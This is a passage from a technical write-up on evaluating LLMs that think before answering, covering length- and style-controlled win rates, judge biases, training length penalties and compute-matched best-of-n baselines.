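To estimate φ, the regression needs some prompts on which the model wrote much more than the reference and others on which it wrote about the same amount or less. If the model's answers are longer by nearly the same amount every time, the length term is almost constant, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

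Even with enough variation, the estimate at equal length is less precise than the plain average. In an ordinary linear regression, the standard error at zero length difference is about √(1 + m²) times that of the plain average, where m is the average length difference in standard deviations. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 2.5 when m = 1 and to 3.9 when m = 2. The tanh and the instruction term change the exact figures, but an evaluator should still compute the controlled score's interval by refitting the regression on resampled prompts, rather than reuse the raw score's interval.

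### Truncated answers and regularization

A developer could exploit the adjustment by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones at full length. In the regression, very short responses would then be associated with losses and responses as long as the reference's with wins. With the length difference set to zero, the regression would predict a high win rate on every prompt, including those the model had failed.

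Dubois and colleagues tried this on outputs from GPT-4. The doctored outputs had a raw win rate of only 3.7% but a controlled win rate of 25.9%. The published method therefore adds a regularization penalty on large values of φ during fitting. When the length and model terms can both explain a loss, the penalty makes the fit attribute more of it to the model term. This reduced the doctored outputs' controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

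Thinking models can produce the same pattern without anyone trying to cheat. Wu and colleagues found that their thinking copy sometimes drafted and evaluated repeatedly without ever giving a final answer. A model that hits its token limit while thinking also returns an empty or broken response. These failed responses are short and lose, so they can raise φ and make the controlled score too high.

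A simple fix is to fit the regression only on complete responses, then count the failures as losses. If 5% of responses are missing and the controlled win rate on the rest is 55%, the overall win rate is 0.95 × 55%, or 52.3%.

### Length-balanced and length-normalized win rates

A length-balanced win rate splits the prompts by whether the model wrote more or less than the reference, then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. Suppose a model writes more on 700 of 805 prompts and wins 60% of them, and writes less on the other 105 and wins 40%. Its raw win rate is 57.4%, and its length-balanced win rate is 50%.

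This method is easy to compute and explain, but half of the result depends on 105 prompts. The standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the raw rate. The method also treats a response that is ten characters longer the same as one that is 2,000 characters longer.

A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues got the best results by dividing by a scaled logistic function of that difference. The result is not a true win rate, because the two models' scores may not add up to 100%. For example, if the model with longer answers wins 70% of the time, and the divisor is 1.2 for that model and 0.8 for the other, the adjusted scores are 58.3% and 37.5%, which add up to 95.8%.

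The table compares the methods. Sensitivity to prompting is the relative spread of a model's scores across the concise, standard and verbose prompts. The last row shows how many points the truncation trick gains.

| Measure | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity to prompting | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
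| Gain from truncation | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

Length control does best on the first two measures. But the correlations come from only 38 models, and the increase from 0.94 to 0.98 has a p-value of 0.07, which is only suggestive evidence of a real improvement. Chatbot Arena's voters also like long answers, so agreeing with their rankings does not prove that the adjustment has isolated quality.

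For a single pair of models, the length-balanced rate is still a useful check on the regression. If the two estimates differ by several points, the evaluator should look at how many prompts fall on each side and whether one side contains most of the failures.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Style control extends the same idea to formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in 2024 by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, adds four features to the site's Bradley–Terry regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

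β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄,

where β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and each c is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. Ranking the models by β alone gives the style-controlled leaderboard.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two responses' values by their sum and then normalizes the result. Before normalization, the length difference is 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term uses the absolute difference, so it treats both pairs alike.

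Length had the largest weight (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Between two equally strong models, one unit of the normalized length feature corresponds to a win rate of 56.2%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer responses contain more lists. Each weight therefore depends on which other features are in the regression, so a small weight on lists does not mean that voters ignore them.

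The adjustment changed the overall ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

Arena-Hard applies the same kind of regression to a machine judge's verdicts. Bhaskar and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores with this adjustment and Wu and colleagues report them without it, so a four-point gain in one study is not directly comparable to a four-point gain in the other.

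Style control uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate weight for each. A shared weight is more stable because it is estimated from every battle. But it reflects how length relates to winning across all the models, most of which may pad their answers. If a thinking model's extra words are more useful than average, the shared weight lowers its score too much. The scores also depend on which models are in the fit, so an evaluator should include both arms of a comparison in the same regression.

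The right weight also differs between tasks. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena (the successor to Chatbot Arena) returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes there differently than in chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases it had found in one source of votes. Voters favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

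LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives an example that is directly relevant to thinking models. Writing out reasoning in a response can make the response both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length.

### When the control removes part of the effect of thinking

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a data company, shows how this can happen. The company collected votes from people using its chat application. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The report's regression controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. The leaderboard includes three Claude models with and without extended thinking, and the table gives their ranks under different controls.

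| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The thinking versions tie in two pairs and trail in the third when no controls are applied, but trail in every pair once all three controls are added. Scale AI concludes that extra computation offers limited benefit for everyday conversation. The uncontrolled ranks support that conclusion for this set of prompts, most of which are easy, but the thinking versions did better on the harder prompts in direct matches between the two versions.

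The controlled ranks are weaker evidence. Users preferred responses that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may associate waiting with careful work. But thinking also makes responses slower, so if it improves them, slower responses will tend to be better and the regression can attribute that improvement to loading time. The thinking version then drops in the ranking because the regression controls for a consequence of thinking.

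Controlling for length carries the same risk when thinking makes a response longer by making it more complete. In the worked example above, the score falls from 65.9% to 55.0%, and the regression cannot separate the part of that 10.9-point drop due to padding from the part due to useful additions. φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning across prompts, so it will be large if voters like long answers, but also if the model writes more when it has more useful content to include.

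Experiments that change length and content separately are more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare its ordinary answers with altered ones. The ordinary answers beat versions that repeated the same text three times and versions full of broad, unrelated detail. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

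They conclude that length affects the verdict mostly through the amount of information in a response, which they measure with conditional entropy. These results show that this judge was not responding only to word count, and that an adjustment for length alone will sometimes remove credit a response earned for its substance. The results do not show that the judge rewards only useful information, because entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and is a poor guide to whether the user needed it.

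An evaluator can tell which case applies by reading a sample of pairs in which the thinking model wrote more and won. Annotators mark the passages in the longer response that the direct response lacks and judge whether each helps with the request. The raw win rate is closer to what a user would experience if most of these passages help, and the length-controlled rate is closer if most are introductions and summaries.

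### Two controlled scores are not an equal-length match

The length term in AlpacaEval's regression uses only the response. A model that writes 50 words of thought and one that writes 5,000 get the same adjustment if their responses are equally long. A controlled score therefore doesn't measure how much computation the thought took. The evaluation script has to remove the thought before measuring length, because otherwise the regression would count the hidden text as part of the visible response and correct for its length.

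The controlled scores also compare each Llama copy with GPT-4 Turbo, whose responses average 2,049 characters, rather than with the other copy. After one round of training, the thinking copy's responses were shorter than that on average and the direct copy's were longer (though on different prompts), so the regression may be adjusting their scores in opposite directions.

Each adjustment also uses its own φ, so the gap between the models can depend on the response length at which they are compared. At the reference's length, the thinking copy leads by 52.5% to 48.4%. Neither study reports φ, but if it were 0.2 for the thinking copy and 0.6 for the direct one, and the standard deviation of the length difference were the same for both, the order could reverse. With responses one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the regression would predict 56.3% for the thinking copy and 59.7%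 for the direct one.

Dubois and colleagues point out that the fitted coefficients can predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard. This is convenient for comparing many models, but it relies on results against GPT-4 Turbo carrying over to other opponents.

For one thinking model and one direct model, it is better to run the match and fit the regression to its verdicts:

P(thinking model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s)),

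where Δ is now the difference between the two models' responses. The length-controlled head-to-head win rate is logistic(θ). This needs only two coefficients. It leaves out AlpacaEval's difficulty estimates, which describe how hard each prompt is for GPT-4 Turbo and so matter less here.

The evaluator should publish the raw win rate, the controlled rate, φ and the distribution of Δ. If few prompts have responses of similar length, the controlled rate is mostly extrapolation, and a design that changes the lengths directly would be more convincing.

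### Controlling length without a regression

#### Length instructions

The most direct method is to give both models the same limit, such as 200 words, and compare their answers. An evaluator who assigns several limits at random across prompts can also test whether the benefit of thinking depends on answer length. LMSYS names randomized trials of this kind as the next step for its own work.

Length instructions suit products with a real length limit, such as a voice assistant or a short summary box. They are less suitable for estimating how the models behave in ordinary use, because a limit changes the task. Models also follow limits imperfectly, and a thinking model might come closer by checking its draft against the limit. That would be a real benefit of thinking, but the responses would still differ in length. The evaluator should report actual lengths and keep responses that miss the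 limit, since dropping them would favor whichever model misses it more often.

#### Length-matched pairs

Another approach is to compare only responses of about the same length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that has reference answers in several length ranges and compares each response with the one in its range. Preference training with DPO improved TÜLU 2 models on both benchmarks, but the gain was larger on the original AlpacaEval, so part of the gain there came with longer responses.

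To compare two models head to head, an evaluator can draw several responses per prompt from each model and pair the two closest in length, without looking at their quality. Matching avoids the regression's assumptions about the shape of the length effect, and readers can inspect the pairs. It works well when the models' response lengths overlap. Otherwise, the closest pair combines an unusually short response from one model with an unusually long one from the other, so the comparison doesn't represent what users get.

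#### A length penalty in training

A developer can also train both models to avoid needless length. Wu and colleagues did this by changing the scores that decide which outputs win and lose. For each prompt, they replace the reward model's score s for a response of length l with

N(s) − ρ × N(l),

where N subtracts the average over the responses to that prompt and divides by their standard deviation. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and they usually kept it between 0 and 0.5.

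Suppose one response has a normalized score of 1.4 and a normalized length of 1.5, and another has a score of 1.1 and a length of −0.2. Without a length penalty, the first ranks higher. With ρ = 0.3, the first response's score drops to 0.95 and the second's rises to 1.16, so the shorter response becomes the example to imitate. The order changes once ρ exceeds about 0.18.

When ρ was just large enough to keep winning responses from being longer on average than losing ones, neither copy's responses grew much during training. Without the penalty, the direct copy's responses grew by about 15% in one round. However, N rescales each prompt separately, so the penalty does not distinguish trivial differences in length from large ones. If a prompt's responses differ by only about 50 characters, a slightly longer response is penalized as much as one that is 1,000 characters longer on a prompt whose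 responses vary more in length.

A training penalty is the right choice for a developer who wants shorter responses, because the regression changes only the reported score and users still receive the long answers. But the penalty does not replace controls in the evaluation, because it doesn't guarantee that the thinking and direct models produce answers of equal length. It can also train a model to leave out useful material if the reward model scores that material too low.

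#### Telling the judge to ignore length

Telling the judge to ignore length may not be enough. Wu and colleagues instructed one of their judges not to let length influence its evaluation, but training with that judge still required a stronger length penalty than training with the other.

Stronger instructions to ignore a feature of an answer can make judges miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favor answers with citations. In one test, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting argument. Two human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. Stronger instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from favoring cited answers but also led them to call many of these pairs ties. The judges still distinguished right answers from wrong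 ones with at least 93% accuracy.

Their experiments are about citations, so an instruction about length might work differently. But the benefit of thinking on everyday requests is often a moderate difference of this kind. If a thinking model is better on 60 of 100 prompts and worse on 40, and a strict instruction turns half of each group into ties, its win rate falls from 60% to 55%, counting each tie as half a win. An evaluator who changes the judge's prompt should therefore report the share of ties before and after.

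Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the judgment into two calls. The first rewrites both answers without their citations but keeps their content, and the second compares the rewritten versions. This recovered the correct preference in 96.5% to 100% of cases. A similar rewrite could remove padding and formatting, but it would require an extra call and might drop useful content.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares two other approaches, warning the judge about a specific bias and having it criticize its own verdict before judging again. It tests verbosity bias on 500 examples based on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where extra words do not make a wrong answer right. Success on these problems would not show that a judge can tell padding from useful detail in a meal plan.

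Length is only one of several surface features that influence judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve biases, including length, authority and sentiment, and finds that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several. On one set of pairs with identical content, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, and added length did not explain the effect. If a thinking model learns to sound more authoritative without writing more, a length-controlled win rate will not separate that change from an improvement in quality.

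### Is AlpacaEval still informative?

AlpacaEval's rankings were already hard to take at face value in September 2024, when the thinking version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached third place on the leaderboard, behind only two versions of GPT-4. Its length-controlled score was 52.5%, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. But on Arena-Hard, the larger model led by 46.6% to 37.3%.

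Wu and colleagues had not trained on AlpacaEval's prompts, but preference training had taught their model to write responses that reward models score highly, and GPT-4 apparently scored them highly too. Even the copy that answered directly scored 48.4%. Length control could not correct for this improvement because it did not come from length.

The other problem is that GPT-4 Turbo, the reference and judge, dates from November 2023. A model that beats it on 95% of the 805 prompts loses only about 40, so any comparison between two such models depends on a few dozen verdicts. Some of those verdicts are probably mistakes, since the judge is weaker than the models it compares. The length adjustment is also based on less information when nearly every verdict is a win.

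Researchers still use the benchmark. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing small open models that differ in one part of their training and score near 50%, as in the two main studies of thinking and preference. The difference in their scores then reflects that change, and it matters less that the leaderboard exaggerates how good both models are.

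For current frontier models, an evaluator should keep the regression but replace the reference, the judge and the prompts. The simplest new reference is the direct model, compared head-to-head with the reasoning model. Because the two are a matched pair, the win rate is unlikely to be near 0% or 100%.

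## Matching the inference compute

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gave 150 school math problems to a model with 3 billion parameters. With one attempt at each problem, the model solved 83.3%. When three copies of the model debated their answers, the score rose to 86.7%, but the debate used nine times as many tokens. When the model used that many tokens on repeated attempts and gave its most common answer, it solved 89.0%. The 2.3-point difference is within sampling error, so debate may be no worse than repeated attempts, but there is no sign that it adds anything beyond the tokens it uses.

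A thinking model raises the same problem, so an evaluator should give the direct model the same inference compute before crediting the thinking model's wins to thinking. On open-ended requests, the usual way to use that compute is best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one scored highest by a selector, such as a reward model or a judge.

### What to count

The account for one request should include everything the system computes before the user has a complete response.

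- **Thought tokens.** Some providers show only a summary of the thought, so the count should come from the usage figures that arrive with the response, not from the visible text.
- **Response tokens.** These differ between the arms too, and a shorter response can pay for part of a thought.
- **Prompt tokens.** The request for a thought is itself text that the model has to read. The prompt that asks for a draft and an evaluation in *Thinking LLMs* adds about 35 words.
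- **Discarded outputs.** If a share q of outputs lack the marker before the response, and the evaluator samples again each time, a usable output costs 1/(1 − q) times as much as a single attempt. A 10% failure rate adds 11% to the bill.
- **Selector calls.** A reward model reads the prompt and every candidate response. A judge that compares two responses at a time can cost far more. Ranking eight candidates by comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while a knockout tournament takes seven.

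Training costs belong in a separate account, since a developer pays them once and users' requests do not add to them.

Measuring inference compute is safer than estimating it from a method's description. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which a model checks its answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. The smallest model marked its answer correct on every question and never tried again. Reflexion used 323 tokens per school math problem, barely more than the 292 used by a single attempt. A thinking model that skips its thought on easy prompts would also use less compute than its description suggests.

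### Tokens, FLOPs, price and time

Two systems can use equal compute by one measure and very different amounts by another. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the direct model responds with 700. The thinking model writes an 800-token thought and a 600-token response. The alternative is best-of-2 with the direct model, where a reward model of the same size selects the response. An output token costs five times as much as an input token. The table gives each system's compute relative to one direct response.

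| Unit | Thinking model | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| FLOPs | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Price | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Time until the response is complete | 2.0 | just over 1 |

FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that hardware performs. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Reading a response with an 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing it with an 8-billion-parameter language model, so the selector doubles the compute for best-of-2. A count of generated tokens omits this compute because a reward model generates none. The equal sizes are realistic, since ArmoRM, the reward model behind the main results in *Thinking LLMs*, is the same size as the model it trained.

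A model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to write new tokens one after another. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish serial scaling, where a model writes one longer output, from parallel scaling, where it draws several outputs side by side. A thought is serial, so the user waits for all of it, whereas best-of-n is parallel, so with enough spare hardware the user waits only for the slowest sample and the scoring.

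The methods also differ in when the user sees the response. A direct model can stream its response as it writes. The thinking model in the example shows nothing for 800 tokens, then streams its response. Best-of-2 shows nothing until both candidates are complete and scored, then shows the whole response at once.

Mirzaei measures compute in generated tokens because time depends on the hardware and on how many requests run together. He also tests how much leaving out input tokens matters for a version of best-of-n in which the model reads its own eight solutions and picks one. That method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for repeated attempts with a vote. Counting input as well as output widened its deficit from 7.7 to 9.1 points in one setting and from 14.1 to 16.8 in another.

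Counting generated tokens is usually enough to compare two modes of the same model when neither uses a selector. If the models differ in size or one arm uses a selector, the evaluator needs to measure FLOPs or price, because a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes much more compute than one from an 8-billion-parameter model. A company choosing a chat product should also measure waiting time.

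### The account for Thought Preference Optimization

Thinking models do not always use more inference compute. The table gives each copy's average output length in characters on training prompts, and its AlpacaEval score, after one round of training in *Thinking LLMs*.

| Copy | Thought | Response | Total | Total relative to direct | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2,787 | 2,787 | 1.00 | 37.5 |
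| Thinking, generic prompt | 606 | 1,638 | 2,244 | 0.81 | 32.7 |
| Thinking, specific prompt | 1,613 | 1,431 | 3,044 | 1.09 | 31.0 |

The thinking copy wrote about a fifth less than the direct copy in total with the generic prompt, and 9% more with the specific prompt. In both cases, a second direct response would have exceeded the thinking copy's compute, so the ordinary comparison of one response from each copy was already close to compute-matched at this stage.

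The thinking copies' visible responses were 41% and 49% shorter than the direct copy's. Most of this difference came from the prompts rather than training. Before training, the seed model wrote 2,878 characters when it responded directly, but 1,717 after a generic thought and 1,300 after a specific one.

These figures are evidence against both longer answers and a larger budget as explanations for a gain. But the thinking copies used part of their budget before the response began, while the direct copy used none. Comparing total length cannot show whether this earlier computation helps regardless of the thought's content, so testing that requires placebo thoughts.

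Both thinking copies were also behind after the first round, so there was no gain to explain yet. They took the lead in the second round with ArmoRM as the reward model, and in the third with the larger pairwise judge. For these later rounds, Wu and colleagues give only the lengths of the thoughts. Generic thoughts shrank to 314 characters by the fourth round. Specific thoughts averaged 1,320 characters in the third round, which produced the best AlpacaEval score, and 1,494 in the fourth, which produced the best Arena-Hard score.

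If responses kept their first-round lengths, the thinking copy with the specific prompt would have written 0.99 times as much as the direct copy in the third round and 1.05 times as much in the fourth. Any claim about the final models should rest on the measured lengths of their responses, but only a large change in length would overturn the conclusion. For the third-round copy to write as much as two direct responses of 2,787 characters, its visible responses would have had to grow to about 4,250 characters, three times their earlier length, which is unlikely because training penalized length.

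Character counts only approximate token counts, and resampling failed outputs would add to the thinking copy's compute. If 10% of its outputs had failed, for example, the first-round ratio for the specific prompt would rise from 1.09 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues found longer thoughts for research, art and writing than for conversation, math and general knowledge, so an evaluator who reports results by category should also calculate the compute ratio for each category.

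### Building a best-of-n baseline

When the thinking model does cost substantially more, the evaluator can build the baseline in five steps.

1. Run both models on validation prompts and record the average cost of a thinking output (C_T), of a direct response (C_D) and of scoring one direct response (s), all in the same unit.
2. Choose n so that n × (C_D + s) is as close as possible to C_T. If only one direct response fits the budget, it needs no selector.
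3. Choose the selector on validation prompts, and do not use the judge that will decide the final comparison. A selector that shares the judge's biases can win for the wrong reasons.
4. Choose a sampling temperature, which controls how much the responses to one prompt vary.
5. Send the selected response and the thinking model's single response to the judge, and record what each arm actually spent.

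The unit chosen in the first step can change how many responses the budget covers. In the example above, the thinking model's budget covers best-of-2 if the evaluator counts generated tokens, but only a single response if the evaluator counts FLOPs. By price, the budget falls between the two, and the evaluator would spend exactly the right amount by using best-of-2 on a random 67% of prompts and one unscored response on the rest. Mirzaei's linear interpolation between the scores for neighboring values of n estimates the result of such a mixture.

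The temperature matters because selection cannot help when the candidates are identical. A higher temperature adds variety but can lower the quality of each candidate. On a set of competition math problems, the 3-billion-parameter model that Mirzaei tested scored 61.3% when it always took the most likely next token and 55.7% when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7. After correction for the number of comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. An evaluator should still include the direct model's best single response as a baseline, in case selecting from several worse responses does not make up for their lower quality.

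It is more informative to measure the baseline at many values of n than at one. Mirzaei generated 16 attempts per question and then drew smaller sets from that pool to estimate the score at each budget. For best-of-n with a reward model, the same idea gives an exact formula. Generate K responses per prompt, rank them by the selector's score, and have the judge compare each one with the thinking model's response. The expected verdict for best-of-n on that prompt is

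Σ v_r × C(K − r, n − 1)/C(K, n),

where v_r is the verdict for the response ranked r, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the response ranked r is the highest-ranked of n responses drawn at random from the pool. With K = 4 and n = 2, the four responses get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Averaging over prompts gives the win rate at every n up to K. The cost is K judge calls per prompt.

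The resulting curve shows the value of n at which the direct model matches the thinking model. Suppose one response from the thinking model uses as much compute as two scored direct responses. If the direct model needs five responses to match the thinking model, thinking is the better use of compute. If it needs two, the methods are equally efficient. A single comparison at n = 2 would show which method did better, but not how many samples the direct model needs to match the thinking model.

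### The win rate of best-of-n

How much should a second sample help? Start with a selector that always agrees with the judge, and assume there are no ties. Best-of-n draws n responses from the direct model, and its opponent is one more response from the same model. These n + 1 responses are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The selected response loses only if the opponent's response is the best of all, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate is therefore

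n/(n + 1).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves this result assuming that a single underlying reward determines both the selection and the verdict.

| n | Win rate over one sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 88.9% |
| 16 | 94.1% |

Best-of-n's win rate over a single response from the same direct model rises by 16.7 points from one sample to two, but by only 5.2 points from eight to 16. If thinking helps, best-of-n will win less often against the thinking model, and the evaluator has to run that comparison to find out how much less.

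A real selector sometimes disagrees with the judge. For n = 2 there is a simple way to estimate the damage. Give each response a rank from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the model's other responses that it would beat. The better of two random responses has an average rank of 2/3, and the worse has an average of 1/3. If the selector picks the better one with probability a, however large the difference between them, the win rate over a fresh sample is

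a × 2/3 + (1 − a) × 1/3 = (1 + a)/3.

A selector that agrees with the judge on 70% of pairs gives 56.7% rather than 66.7%, and one that guesses gives 50%. The 56.7% estimate is probably a little low, because selectors tend to make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and those mistakes lower the win rate less.

The AlpacaEval scores of the two Llama copies imply that the thinking copy would beat the other about 54% of the time. By this formula, best-of-2 would reach the same win rate over a single direct response with a selector that agrees with the judge only 62% of the time. But best-of-2 requires generating two direct responses, while an output from the thinking copy, at first-round lengths, takes about as much compute as one. On this rough estimate, thinking seems to need less compute for a gain of that size.

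Inconsistent judges also lower the win rate. If a judge reverses its verdict at random on 10% of pairs, a perfect selector's win rate at n = 4 falls from 80% to 74%. A lack of variety in the responses lowers it too, because a model that writes nearly the same response every time produces many ties.

Best-of-n can also change response length. Average length changed little when Gui and colleagues used it with n = 8 on a dialogue task, but a selector biased toward long answers would pick longer candidates. The evaluator should therefore apply the same length checks to the best-of-n arm as to the thinking arm.

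### Why more samples can hurt

With a perfect selector, a larger n always helps. With an imperfect one, a larger pool is also more likely to contain a response that the selector overrates. Sriraman and Block study this trade-off mathematically. They measure the selector's error, ε, as the share of pairs of ordinary responses that it ranks differently from the true preference, with a tie on one side only counted as half an error. They then compare best-of-n with any other way of producing responses, which they call the comparator. Apart from a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most

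n × ε × log(1/ε) + E(M), with M = n/log(1/ε).

The first term grows with n and represents responses that the selector overrates. The second shrinks with n and represents good responses that the direct model is unlikely to draw. E(M) is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the direct model's. For example, if half of the comparator's responses are of a kind that the direct model writes 1% of the time, E(10) is 0.5 − 10 × 0.01, or 0.4, and E(M) reaches zero only at M = 50.

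Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The comparison is with methods that can only draw responses from the direct model and score them with the given reward model. This makes best-of-n a strong baseline. Earlier theory had found it suboptimal for a different goal, maximizing the average reward of the responses.

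The theorem does not determine which n to use. With a selector that errs on 30% of pairs, the first term is already about 1.4 at n = 4, larger than any possible difference between two win rates. A practical approach is to try increasing values of n on validation prompts and stop when the judge's verdicts stop improving, even if the selector's scores keep rising. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that win rate tends to rise with n, but that too large an n can make responses worse.

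Sriraman and Block propose a safer variant that draws a large pool and returns a random response from the top fraction, such as the top quarter. Drawing more samples then no longer pushes the choice toward the responses the selector overrates most. In a compute-matched comparison, however, the extra samples count toward the budget, so the plain version with a small n is usually better.

The theorem also does not rank best-of-n against thinking, because a thinking model does not draw from the direct model's distribution. The thinking model could instead be the theorem's comparator. If thinking mostly makes the direct model's good responses more frequent, a few samples from the direct model will include responses just as good. If thinking produces responses that the direct model would almost never write, E(M) stays large at any practical n. For example, a direct model that misses the nut allergy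 in a meal plan request 99 times out of 100 will usually miss it in all four attempts, leaving the selector no plan that accounts for it.

### What equal-token experiments have found

Most experiments that match compute use majority voting, in which the model answers several times and returns its most common answer. This works when correct answers are identical or nearly so, as in a math problem where eleven of sixteen attempts might give 42. It fails for poems, because all sixteen attempts will differ and each will get one vote. Returning the response most similar to the others would favor typical poems, and the best one may well be unusual. Best-of-n avoids the problem because a selector only needs to rank the responses.

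The broadest recent comparison with majority voting is a preprint by Mirzaei that covers seven methods, three sizes of Qwen2.5 model (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and two sets of math problems. He did not run every method on the largest model, which leaves 36 comparisons. In each, he measured the method's average token count and compared the method's accuracy with that of majority voting at the same count.

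No method was reliably better than voting. In ten of the 36 comparisons, the method was reliably worse than voting after correction for the number of methods in each setting, and two of those results held after correction for all 36 comparisons. The other 26 were inconclusive. With 150 problems per set, the experiment could typically detect differences of five or six points, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

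All ten losses came from methods in which the model inspects its own work. In Self-Refine, for instance, the model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times. Self-Refine used about five to six times as many tokens as a single attempt, but its accuracy was identical in five of the six settings and lower in the sixth. On the competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with voting at equal compute.

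Self-Refine resembles the specific prompt in *Thinking LLMs*, which also asks for a draft and an evaluation. But Mirzaei tested models that had not been trained to criticize their own answers, and Llama also did badly with thoughts before it was trained to use them. His results are therefore a reason for caution about prompted reflection, but weaker evidence about models that have learned to use their thoughts.

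More elaborate methods do not always lose. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces DOLORES, an agent that breaks a task into smaller ones and handles them in separate model calls. DOLORES used several times as many tokens as the strongest competing method on each benchmark, so the researchers ran that method K times per task and took a majority vote, where K is the ratio of the two token counts, rounded up. All the systems used Qwen3-32B, and scores range from 0 to 1.

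| Benchmark | K | Rival, one run | Rival, vote over K runs | DOLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 3 | 0.313 | 0.337 | 0.346 |
| PhantomWiki | 10 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.369 |
| DeepSearchQA | 3 | 0.155 | 0.159 | 0.241 |
| Oolong-real | 4 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.132 |

DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks, but only two of the leads are convincing. On SynthWorlds, its lead of 0.009 is smaller than the standard error of its score, 0.013. On DeepSearchQA, the lead nearly disappears when DOLORES is compared with the rival's score of 0.230 from the study's main experiment. The leads on PhantomWiki and Oolong-real are much larger than their standard errors. Voting helped the rivals little, apparently because separate runs tended to fail in the same way.

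Methods matched on token count can still differ in other ways. For DOLORES, the researchers wrote worked examples into the prompts, showing how to break down tasks like those in each benchmark. Without these examples, DOLORES scored below a single run of the competing method on all four benchmarks. The DOLORES result shows that a well-designed procedure can beat repeated sampling, but much of the design came from people who knew what the tasks would look like.

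Both studies measure accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, not a judge's preferences between open-ended responses. Both test whether a more elaborate way of reasoning beats several rounds of a simpler one. Neither compares reasoning with no reasoning, since each of Mirzaei's repeated attempts is a full written solution and the Qwen3 model behind DOLORES and its rivals generates reasoning before its answer.

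We don't yet know whether thinking is a better use of compute than extra samples on open-ended requests such as poems, meal plans and advice. Comparing a trained thinking model with its matched direct baseline, using best-of-n for the baseline at equal inference compute, would settle the question. *Thinking LLMs* does not include this comparison, and neither equal-token study can substitute for it.

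### Does the selector bring in outside information?

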